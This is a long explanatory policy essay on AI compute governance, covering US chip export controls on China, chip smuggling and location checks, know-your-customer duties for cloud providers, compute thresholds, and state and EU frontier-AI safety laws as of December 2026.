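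Nvidia's H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 16,000 (2,000 times 8). Any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence for China. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored about 2,400 but had fast memory, which matters more for running a model than for training one.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate score | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
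| H800 | 16,000 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Halted in April 2025, allowed again from July 2025 |
| H200 | 16,000 | BIS has considered applications case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | Not allowed |

Days before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. Eighteen close allies would have been able to buy freely, most other countries would have faced caps, and China and other countries under a US arms embargo would have remained shut out. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg told exporters at the time that the rule also covered the weights of the most capable closed models. BIS exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one. The limit on weights would therefore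 have risen whenever someone released a better open-weight model, much as the MTOPS limit rose as desktop computers became faster.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the diffusion rule and not enforce it. A year later, BIS (2026) still described a "non-enforcement policy", not a repeal. In the same guidance, BIS reminded exporters that a Chinese company still needs a licence even for chips it installs in another country. That requirement dates from November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

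Policy on sales to China itself changed repeatedly. The administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. That December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January 2026, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. This was a large concession because the H200's performance score is more than six times the H20's.

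By late November the Commerce Department had approved the sale of about 880,000 of the less advanced American chips to Chinese buyers, according to Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The Pentagon says some of the buyers have ties to the Chinese military. If all 880,000 were H200s, they would nearly match the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. However, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported on 18 November that Nvidia had stopped these sales.

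The next day a new BIS rule took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it restored licence requirements for several groups of countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers would pass chips on to China. American-headquartered buyers in those five countries are exempt. The rule also covers data centres abroad that rent restricted chips to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. In effect, the administration has rebuilt part of the worldwide licensing that it refused to enforce in 2025.

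### Smuggling and location checks

In 2025 federal investigators in Texas broke up a smuggling ring that allegedly used a simple method, replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to a California company with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of servers. American authorities are also investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, passed large numbers of chips to Chinese customers. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people were smuggling the company's chips abroad, according to AFP's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

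Other buyers may not need to smuggle chips. CBS News reported in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* that both companies have Chinese owners. Yang (2026) found in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that universities the US government had specifically listed bought Nvidia chips.

Estimates of how many chips smugglers have taken to China are rough. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A newer estimate is much larger. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

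A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power a little over a million H100s. Newer chips would provide more computing power from the same electricity. On that estimate, smuggling may have roughly doubled the computing power in Chinese hands, but the total would still be only a little more than OpenAI was using in December 2025.

Since customs officers cannot inspect every shipment, some legislators want the chips to report their own location. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, proposed in May 2025, would require exporters to build location checks into advanced chips. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of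 the server. A chip 2,500 kilometres away would need about 17 milliseconds at minimum. The owner could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away.

Nvidia, facing hearings in Congress, said on 30 November that it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies where their chips are. It also offered to support limits on chip transfers that Congress sets, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Because the industry is concentrated, one company could require this verification for most of the world's accelerators, an advantage that officials trying to control encryption never had. Concentration also makes enforcement depend heavily on a company that earns money from every sale.

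### The effect on Chinese developers

Nvidia clearly lost its Chinese business because of the controls. It once had about 95% of that market, according to *The Nvidia scandal is heightening America's AI rivalry with China* (Chan, 2026). The effect on Chinese AI is harder to measure, because nobody can observe how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. Shaoyu Yuan of New York University told Chan that the strategy did slow them down. In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, similarly said that his company's problem was the bans on chip shipments, not money.

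The ownership figures support this. China has several of the world's largest internet companies, which would surely own a larger share of the world's AI computing power without the controls.

The controls look less effective when judged by model quality. Chinese open-weight models have stayed only months behind the best American ones through four years of controls, probably in part because fast followers need less compute than leaders. Scarcity also gave Chinese engineers a strong reason to use compute efficiently. The controls have probably limited how many large experiments Chinese companies can run and how many customers they can serve, without keeping them from matching a given American model within months.

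### Gallium and the cost-share formula

An owner of a chokepoint could exploit it by raising the price or by refusing to sell. Akimitsu shows with a short formula which threat matters. Suppose a product costs C to make and each unit uses a quantity x of some input at price p. The input's share of the cost is:

θ = p × x / C

If the input's price rises by 1%, the product's cost rises by θ%. In Akimitsu's notation, ∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ.

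A component such as a power converter might cost $100 to make and contain ten cents' worth of gallium, a cost share of 0.001. If the price of gallium rose tenfold, the component would cost $100.90. If the manufacturer could not get gallium at all, it could not make the component. Where θ is close to zero, a supplier gains little influence by raising its price but a great deal by refusing to sell.

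Epoch AI estimates that servers account for about 60% of the lifetime cost of a large AI data centre, so θ is about 0.6. If smugglers charge 50% above the normal price, a Chinese buyer's data centre costs about 30% more. Controls on AI accelerators therefore still act something like a heavy tax when some chips are smuggled. A leaky control on gallium would do almost nothing, since the smugglers' markup would barely raise buyers' costs.

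China, which produces nearly all of the world's raw gallium, has used this chokepoint to restrict exports. In 2023, some months after the first American chip controls, it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, both of which chipmakers use. In December 2024 it banned exports of both metals to the United States. Gallium prices outside China rose sharply. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce, China suspended the ban for about a year but kept the licensing system.

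The truce also covered China's wider controls on rare earths, and the United States postponed a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. The American government had found that it too depended on the other country, for rare earths that only China could supply.

China's hold on gallium may not last, though. Gallium has no dedicated mines, so refiners recover it from the ore they process for aluminium. Western plants process about a third of that ore but recover almost none of its gallium. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing aluminium and zinc plants could yield five times the current world output of gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived. Since 2023, companies have announced recovery projects in six countries, including Australia, Canada and the United States.

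Rare-earth processing and tungsten give China more durable power because no good substitutes exist. A magnet without rare earths is roughly a tenth as strong as the best ones.

### Objections to the controls

China's experience with gallium also suggests the most serious objection to American chip controls, which is that a customer who can't buy a product will learn to make it. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that Washington may be giving Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers an opening that subsidies never could. Huang has made the same case for years. Last year he complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", and said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition only strengthens them.

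Export controls on encryption sent American firms' lost sales to foreign rivals, which could write software as good as Netscape's within months. Chinese chipmakers cannot catch up as easily, because they lack ASML's best machines, mostly cannot use TSMC's factories, and since December 2024 have not been able to buy the best high-bandwidth memory freely. Even if they win customers, they may be unable to make enough chips. The restrictions on machines therefore matter more in the long run than those on finished chips. If China learns to make its own advanced lithography machines, the case for refusing to sell it accelerators becomes much weaker.

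Nvidia has also lost less money than the closure of the Chinese market suggests. Factories, packaging lines and memory makers have struggled to keep up with demand, according to ABC News, so Nvidia can sell other customers most of the chips it would have sold to China. Open sales also would not guarantee Chinese dependence on American technology. When the US government allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it.

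Huang has a better point about software. If Chinese developers spend years writing for Huawei's chips, they will build an alternative to Nvidia's CUDA, and the popularity of Chinese open-weight models could spread it to other countries. Whether chip restrictions are worth that outcome depends on how much a lead in AI matters in the next few years. A stronger Huawei in 2035 is much easier to accept for someone who expects AI to become decisive for military power by 2030 than for someone who expects slower change.

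According to Vermeer, the government lost the fight over encryption partly because it set national security against the interests of American business until it had few allies in industry or the universities. Chip controls face a similar risk, and Nvidia lobbied successfully against them for much of 2025. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues favour governing compute but accept that it could also create new risks to society. An office that can decide who receives computing power can misuse that authority, for example to favour particular firms.

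Foreign governments also have complaints. Under the diffusion rule, France and Germany would have bought chips freely while Poland and Portugal faced caps, although all four belong to the European Union and NATO. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November that his country does not enforce American export controls but does not want smugglers to use it as a conduit. Singapore had helped American officials inspect Megaspeed's premises the year before, but BIS still put the country on its new licence list.

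The United States can probably risk annoying Singapore, but it is less free to annoy the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, whose companies make the lithography machines, the processors and much of the memory and factory equipment. American officials can threaten those companies because they use American technology, but each threat gives the companies a reason to replace it.

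## Should cloud providers have to check who trains AI on their machines?

A company that cannot buy restricted chips can often rent them. For example, engineers in Shanghai can log in to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on the chips there and download the result, without any chip crossing a border. Several proposals would therefore put a *know-your-customer duty* on cloud providers, an obligation to verify who their customers are and, in some versions, to report what those customers do.

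Congress gave internet intermediaries some duties in the 1990s, even though Section 230 freed online services from answering for what their users say. The decade is therefore not a clear precedent against requiring cloud providers to check who trains AI on their machines.

### Wiretaps and takedowns

In the early 1990s the FBI worried that digital telephone networks would make wiretaps impossible. Congress responded with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which required telephone companies to design their networks so that they could isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to police who had a court order. Congress authorised $500 million to help pay to modify older equipment. It exempted "information services" such as email, much as the FCC had left enhanced services alone. A company did not have to decrypt a call that the customer had encrypted if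 the company lacked the key. In 2005 the FCC extended the duty to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network.

Section 230 does not cover copyright, so a company hosting customers' files could be liable for pirated music among them. Section 512, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, protects hosts that meet certain conditions. These include promptly removing a file when the copyright owner sends a valid notice and closing the accounts of repeat infringers. A customer who objects can send a counter-notice, and the host then restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. Copyright owners can also get a subpoena that requires the host to identify the customer.

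Early internet law therefore did place duties on intermediaries, but they were narrower than those proposed today. A host under Section 512 does not have to monitor its customers, and a telephone company under CALEA waits for a court order. Neither law made a company check customers before serving them. Banking is a closer model. Since 2003, American banks have had to verify the identity of anyone opening an account.

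Both laws also had side effects. A host risks little by wrongly removing a file but may be sued for leaving one up, so it has good reason to remove files before investigating. In 2024, American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into several telephone companies, reportedly reaching systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

### What a cloud provider can see

Cloud providers already know a good deal about their customers, because they have to bill them and keep the machines running. For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) interviewed providers and read their privacy policies to find out how much they know.

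| Information | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips rented, and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly |
| Power draw and traffic between machines | Yes, to maintain the cluster | Partly, but the work probably runs slower |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers do | Partly, but the work probably runs slower |
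| Code, training data and model settings | No | Providers normally cannot look |

A know-your-customer duty starts with the customer's identity, which is the fact providers know least reliably. Someone can set up a company in California to rent chips for a Chinese owner, much as Chinese-owned companies there have bought them. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers investigate who ultimately owns the customer, as banks do with risky clients. Doing this for millions of small accounts would be expensive, but it is reasonable for the few customers who rent tens of thousands of accelerators.

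The billing records are much better evidence. A provider can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the hours rented to get the most computing a customer could have done. It can then estimate what kind of work the customer did. Training a frontier model keeps thousands of connected chips steadily busy for weeks and exchanges little data with the outside world, whereas a chatbot answering the public constantly sends and receives data.

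Recent experiments make this kind of classification look practical. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across 1,404 test runs, without seeing any code or data. It used nine readings a second that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power draw and memory use. The program did worse on some runs that the researchers had disguised, and it wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training. A provider that scanned 100,000 ordinary jobs would therefore get about 3,000 false alarms, so it would need to check only its largest customers.

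Those readings come from the chip, so a dishonest data-centre owner might tamper with them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead used an external probe to measure the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200. They could distinguish between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. They tested one chip at a time, which is a long way from auditing a whole data centre.

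No provider can currently verify what a model is learning without reading the customer's code or data. Training a chemical-weapons assistant would look the same to the provider as training a customer-service bot of the same size. Some chips have protected areas that could let a customer prove one fact about a job, such as which safety test it ran, while keeping the rest secret. However, Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

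### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. It drew on two presidential orders. In January 2021 President Trump had ordered identity checks to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers, and in October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added reports on AI training. The proposal would have created three main duties:

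- *Identity checks.* A provider would collect and verify the name, address, means of payment and contact details of every foreign customer, and find out who owned a customer that was a company.
- *Training reports.* A provider would tell the department when it knew that a foreign customer's business could result in the training of a large AI model useful for malicious hacking. Until the department set its own definition, Biden's order drew the line at 10²⁶ FLOP.
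- *Resellers.* A provider would make sure that foreign companies reselling its service ran the same checks, and stop dealing with those that did not.

The department could also have ordered providers to cut off particular foreign customers, or a whole country, over malicious hacking. Heim and colleagues noted that the department would have had no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be dangerous later. The proposal did not cover American customers, because Biden's order made American developers report their own large training runs.

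The Commerce Department had not finished the rule when Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, removing the presidential instruction behind the training reports. The 2021 order on identity checks remained in force, but the proposal stalled. By June 2026, two members of Congress were proposing a much weaker measure. Their bill would let cloud firms voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (IANS, 2026).

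### How many chips does 10²⁶ FLOP take?

The 10²⁶ line sounds abstract, but it converts easily into a rental order. Nvidia's H100 performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Chips in a training run never sustain that speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. If they average 34% of it, the assumption that Heim and colleagues make, the number needed is:

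chips = 10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × seconds)

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, in which one chip completes about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations. The customer therefore needs about 38,000 H100s. Heim and colleagues put the number at around 60,000 for the same period and utilisation, which would fit a chip with roughly two-thirds of the H100's peak speed. A longer rental or newer chips reduce the number:

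| Length of rental | H100s needed | B200s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 115,000 | 50,000 |
| 90 days | 38,000 | 17,000 |
| 180 days | 19,000 | 8,400 |
| One year | 9,400 | 4,100 |

Each row for the H100 comes to about 83 million chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that would cost about $165 million, and 38,000 H100s in their servers would draw nearly 50 megawatts, so a provider is unlikely to overlook such a customer.

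Few providers could fill the order. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have far more chips than it requires, as do CoreWeave and SpaceX, which already rent to frontier developers. Some Chinese cloud companies and some newer firms that specialise in renting out accelerators could probably fill it too. A reasonable guess is one or two dozen providers worldwide, since each would need enough chips free at once and connected by a fast network. A duty on internet access providers in 1999 would have fallen on more than 6,000 American firms. Concentration therefore makes a duty on cloud providers much easier to administer than a similar duty would have been in 1999.

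A customer could still stay under the reporting threshold by dividing the work among providers. Four providers that each rented out 9,500 H100s for 90 days would each count only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the threshold. A customer might also move a half-trained model from one provider to the next. Heim and colleagues want providers to record how fast a customer is computing as well as the total, and to share enough information to notice such patterns. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal under which providers would add up chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the threshold. Either method works only if the providers cooperate, and a customer refused by one provider can also go to another country.

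### Why renting a chip is not an export

American export controls apply when someone sends an item out of the country, sends it on from one foreign country to another, or hands it over within a foreign country. Renting out computing time on a chip involves none of these. In 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing capacity is not in itself an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley Rein, 2026). Cloud companies built their businesses on that advice. This gap in the controls mattered little until 2022, when the government began restricting the best accelerators. After that, a Chinese company that could not import H100s could generally still rent thousands of them in another country, or in the United States.

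The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS license remote access as it licenses exports. The House passed a version in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. It went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from two Republicans and two Democrats. In mid-November, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) still reported only that the House had passed it. If the Senate does not act before the new Congress begins in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

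The bill is broader than its purpose. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) notes that the House text covers any item under export control, not only AI chips, whenever the Commerce Secretary finds that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It also covers access that a company allowed through negligence. The Senate version gives examples, including training AI models that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Under either version, BIS would still have to write the rules, so a company can't tell from the bill which of its customers would need a licence. Wise (2026) warns that the bill could seriously disrupt how cloud firms comply with export law.

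Without waiting for Congress, BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that regulates the renting of chips through their sale. It took effect on 19 November and formally repealed the unenforced diffusion rule. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that restricted chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The operator also needs a licence if it starts serving such companies after the chips arrive. Data centres that already did so have 90 days, until mid-February, to apply. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use.

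According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 750 H100s. A cluster that size is a fiftieth of the one in the example above and would need more than 12 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work across several sites that function as one.

In effect, BIS has created a know-your-customer duty for foreign data-centre operators. They have to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, because they may lose access to American chips if they serve the wrong ones. BIS could reach these foreign companies only because it controls a chokepoint further up the supply chain.

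The rule seems to leave a gap for chips in the United States. When Nvidia sells a chip to a data centre in Virginia, nobody exports it, so a Chinese company could still rent it without an export licence. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close that gap.

### Privacy, rival developers and foreign clouds

The identity checks in the 2024 proposal would have affected a great many harmless people, because even a student in Lagos renting one small server for a website counted as a foreign customer. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had already criticised such checks in 2023 as ineffective against hackers, bad for privacy and harmful to American providers abroad. Requiring checks only for customers who rent at least several thousand accelerators would avoid most of this burden, because hardly any individuals rent that many.

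Large foreign companies have more reason to worry. The European Union's highest court has twice struck down agreements for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States because they did not protect privacy well enough. A European developer might reasonably fear that its provider's reports to Washington would reveal its business plans. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report only when there are grounds to suspect a violation, and that they be allowed to report to the customer's own government if it is an ally. Holding fewer records would also leave less for spies to steal, as the telephone companies' experience shows.

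Cloud firms would also be monitoring their own competitors, as Google would with Anthropic. Google would learn little from counting Anthropic's chip-hours, since it already bills Anthropic for its usage. A duty to inspect code or training data would be far more dangerous, because it would give cloud firms a legal reason to read their competitors' code and data. Regulators could at least borrow from the FCC's 1971 separation rule and require cloud firms to keep compliance records away from the people who build their models.

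The opposite risk is that a cloud provider overlooks a breach because it owns part of the developer and gains when the developer succeeds. Google and Meta train on their own machines and have no outside provider to check them. Heim and colleagues therefore want the duties to cover computing that a company supplies to itself, with outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. A know-your-customer duty adds little for these companies, and regulators would have to deal with them directly.

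Foreign competition limits every version of this requirement. The 2024 proposal would have covered American providers and their resellers, so a customer who disliked the checks could have gone to a foreign cloud. The November rule is harder to escape because it applies to American-designed chips wherever they are, and BIS says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to the United States. But the rule depends on foreign operators being honest about their customers, and it does not cover data centres that run on Chinese chips. That gap will matter more if Huawei and others can make enough of those chips.

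Efficient training weakens a fixed line further. DeepSeek's 2,000 H800s trained V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours, roughly 3% of the 83 million in the example. Under the 10²⁶ line, a provider following the 2024 proposal would not have had to report even a model as good as V3. The November limit would have covered a rented cluster the size of DeepSeek's, because it depends on the customer's headquarters and the number of chips, not on the total computing in one run.

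The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold also becomes outdated quickly. If the compute needed to train a given model keeps halving every eight months, a model that needs 38,000 H100s for 90 days now will need fewer than 5,000 in two years. A provider could therefore alert a government when someone first trains a model with a new level of capability, but not when dozens of others match it later. Lowering the threshold brings back the problem of too many customers to check. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, Biden's order set the threshold at 10²³ FLOP, which takes about 38 H100s for 90 days. Many university laboratories could rent that much, and a provider could not tell whether they were training on DNA or English without looking at the data.

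## Does having few frontier developers make licensing workable?

Google and Meta train models on their own machines, so duties on cloud providers barely affect them. A government can deal with such companies directly through licensing, which requires developers to get official permission before they train, release or export a model. No American or European statute requires a licence to release a frontier model, although the US government has controlled some releases informally since June 2026. Officials could license the few frontier developers far more easily than they could have licensed websites in the 1990s. The harder questions are what they would test and whether licensing would keep new companies out.

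### Licensing websites in 1996

Matthew Gray, who wrote one of the first programs for counting sites while at MIT, estimated that there were about 100,000 websites in January 1996 and 650,000 a year later. Spending one working day on each new site would have taken about 2,200 full-time officials that year.

A large number of licensees doesn't by itself rule out licensing. At the time, the FCC licensed more than 10,000 radio stations, and the states licensed nearly 180 million drivers. But a radio licence prevents a specific harm, since two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, and engineers can trace an unlicensed transmitter. A driving test checks a few skills in half an hour. There was no obvious equivalent for an official to check on a website about model trains. Running one might have cost about $300 a year, so even a modest fee would have deterred many people, and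 anyone who disliked the rules could have moved the site to a computer abroad.

The Constitution was also an obstacle to licensing online publishing. In 1996 Congress made it a crime to show indecent material to minors online, but gave websites a legal defence if they checked visitors' ages. The Supreme Court struck down most of that law in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), partly because age checks would have cost non-commercial sites too much. A licensing requirement would have been even harder to defend, because the First Amendment rarely lets the government require permission before someone speaks.

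Frontier developers differ on nearly every practical point:

| | Websites, 1996 | Frontier developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100,000 in January, 650,000 a year later | Three to five at the frontier |
| Cost of the activity | About $300 a year for a hobbyist | Over $1 billion for a leading training run |
| Detection | Hard, since a site could move abroad in an afternoon | Easier, since a run needs tens of thousands of chips and a large power supply |
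| What an official would check | Nothing in particular | Help with weapons or hacking, and escape from human control |

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that regulators could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. That is few even compared with nuclear regulation, where each dual-use good under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. If ten developers each released ten models a year, an office of 200 people could spend two years of staff time on each model.

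### Permission to train or release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues at universities, think tanks and AI companies, was the most influential early proposal. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. It proposed safety standards, along with registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing. It also called for a way to enforce the standards, possibly including licences for the riskiest activities.

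Belfield describes how such a system could grow in stages. At first, a developer would only notify the government of a planned training run. Later it would have to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do. Eventually the run might need regulators' approval, as rocket launches and some biological experiments do. Regulators could also withhold permission to release the model until the developer had run more tests or added safeguards.

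If officials required a permit for training, they would have to decide before anyone had seen what the model could do. If they required one for release instead, the developer might already have used the model internally for months, for example to write software for its successor. Developers also keep changing models after release, so officials would have to decide how much change requires a new permit.

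### Compute thresholds

Most proposals apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The EU's line is 10²⁵ FLOP, while Biden's 2023 executive order and the recent state laws use 10²⁶. Leading models now take about 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The illustrative rental price of $2 an hour for an H100 gives a rough idea of who could reach each line:

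| Training compute | H100 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 8.3 million | $17 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 83 million | $165 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 830 million | $1.7 billion |

A well-funded start-up can already afford a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues assumed, the same run will cost about $3 million in five years. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more and more companies that are far from the frontier.

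A training-compute threshold can also miss powerful models. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties. The same month OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models largely by reasoning for longer before it answered. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a training threshold does not count this computing because it happens after training. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold.

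Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute will become harder to measure. Developers use models to generate training data, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count the compute that produced it. When a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, some of the work happens twice. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, training and use are no longer separate. Regulators could set a rule for each case, but different states might set different rules, and companies would have a reason to design their training to stay just under the limit.

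*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, is another gap. New York's original 2025 bill explicitly covered it, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The frontier model definition that New York later adopted does not mention it. Foreign developers are also a problem. Moonshot has not disclosed the chips or training hours used for Kimi K3, so an outside regulator would struggle to show whether it meets a compute threshold.

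Still, a compute threshold lets a regulator know before training starts that a run deserves attention. Belfield favours a threshold for this reason, and wants officials to raise it over time so that it covers only a few systems. Raising it would stop the number of covered companies from growing, but the threshold would still miss small models.

### Chips as the enforcement tool

A licence needs a penalty that matters to a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Belfield proposes making access to the best chips conditional on oversight. A developer that refused inspections or trained without permission could not buy or rent enough accelerators for a frontier training run. Internationally, countries would have to join an inspection system before importing advanced chips, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty links nuclear trade to safeguards.

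Officials could enforce licensing through Nvidia and the cloud firms, which already have to check some foreign buyers, so they would not need to find every violator and win a case in court. Belfield accepts that this system would weaken if compute stopped driving progress, if better methods greatly reduced the need for compute, or if developers learned to spread training across many small sites. It would also weaken if Chinese chipmakers could supply anyone the United States refused.

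Conditional access would also give officials great power over individual companies. A company can appeal a fine after paying it, but a developer that loses its chips for six months may fall behind for good while its appeal is pending. A government could punish a company for its politics by delaying its safety review.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to large developers instead of particular models. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. Covered companies could face rules as mild as disclosure or as strict as the licences and constant inspections required of nuclear plants.

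American law regulates banks and insurers as whole companies, because their products change quickly and a failure in one part of the company can endanger the rest. It regulates medicines one drug at a time, because each drug takes years to develop and does not change after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is much more like banking. A permit for each model would not address the risk that a developer lets a spy steal its training methods or uses a flawed model to monitor its own security.

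A spending rule also avoids most of the measurement problems. Regulators can read accounts more easily than training logs, and a company's place at the frontier changes more slowly than its models. A developer could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as a single company. Ball and Ramakrishnan reasonably expect such evasion to be obvious in such a small industry.

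The rule fails when dangerous abilities become cheap to develop. For example, a $1 billion threshold would miss the developer of a future model that cost as little to train as DeepSeek's V3 but could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that the main defence would then be to strengthen critical infrastructure, partly with frontier models. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate companies that trail the frontier.

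### What the law requires in December 2026

In the bills they proposed after SB 1047, state lawmakers shifted from liability towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026 to follow California's model, and Illinois adopted a version in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as one regulatory template with shared definitions and thresholds.

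| Law | Who has the full duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Nearly the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
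| European Union, AI Act | Developers with a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

So of the three states' laws, only California's is in force. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company assesses *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. When the company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, it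 must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, which covers some of what a release permit would miss.

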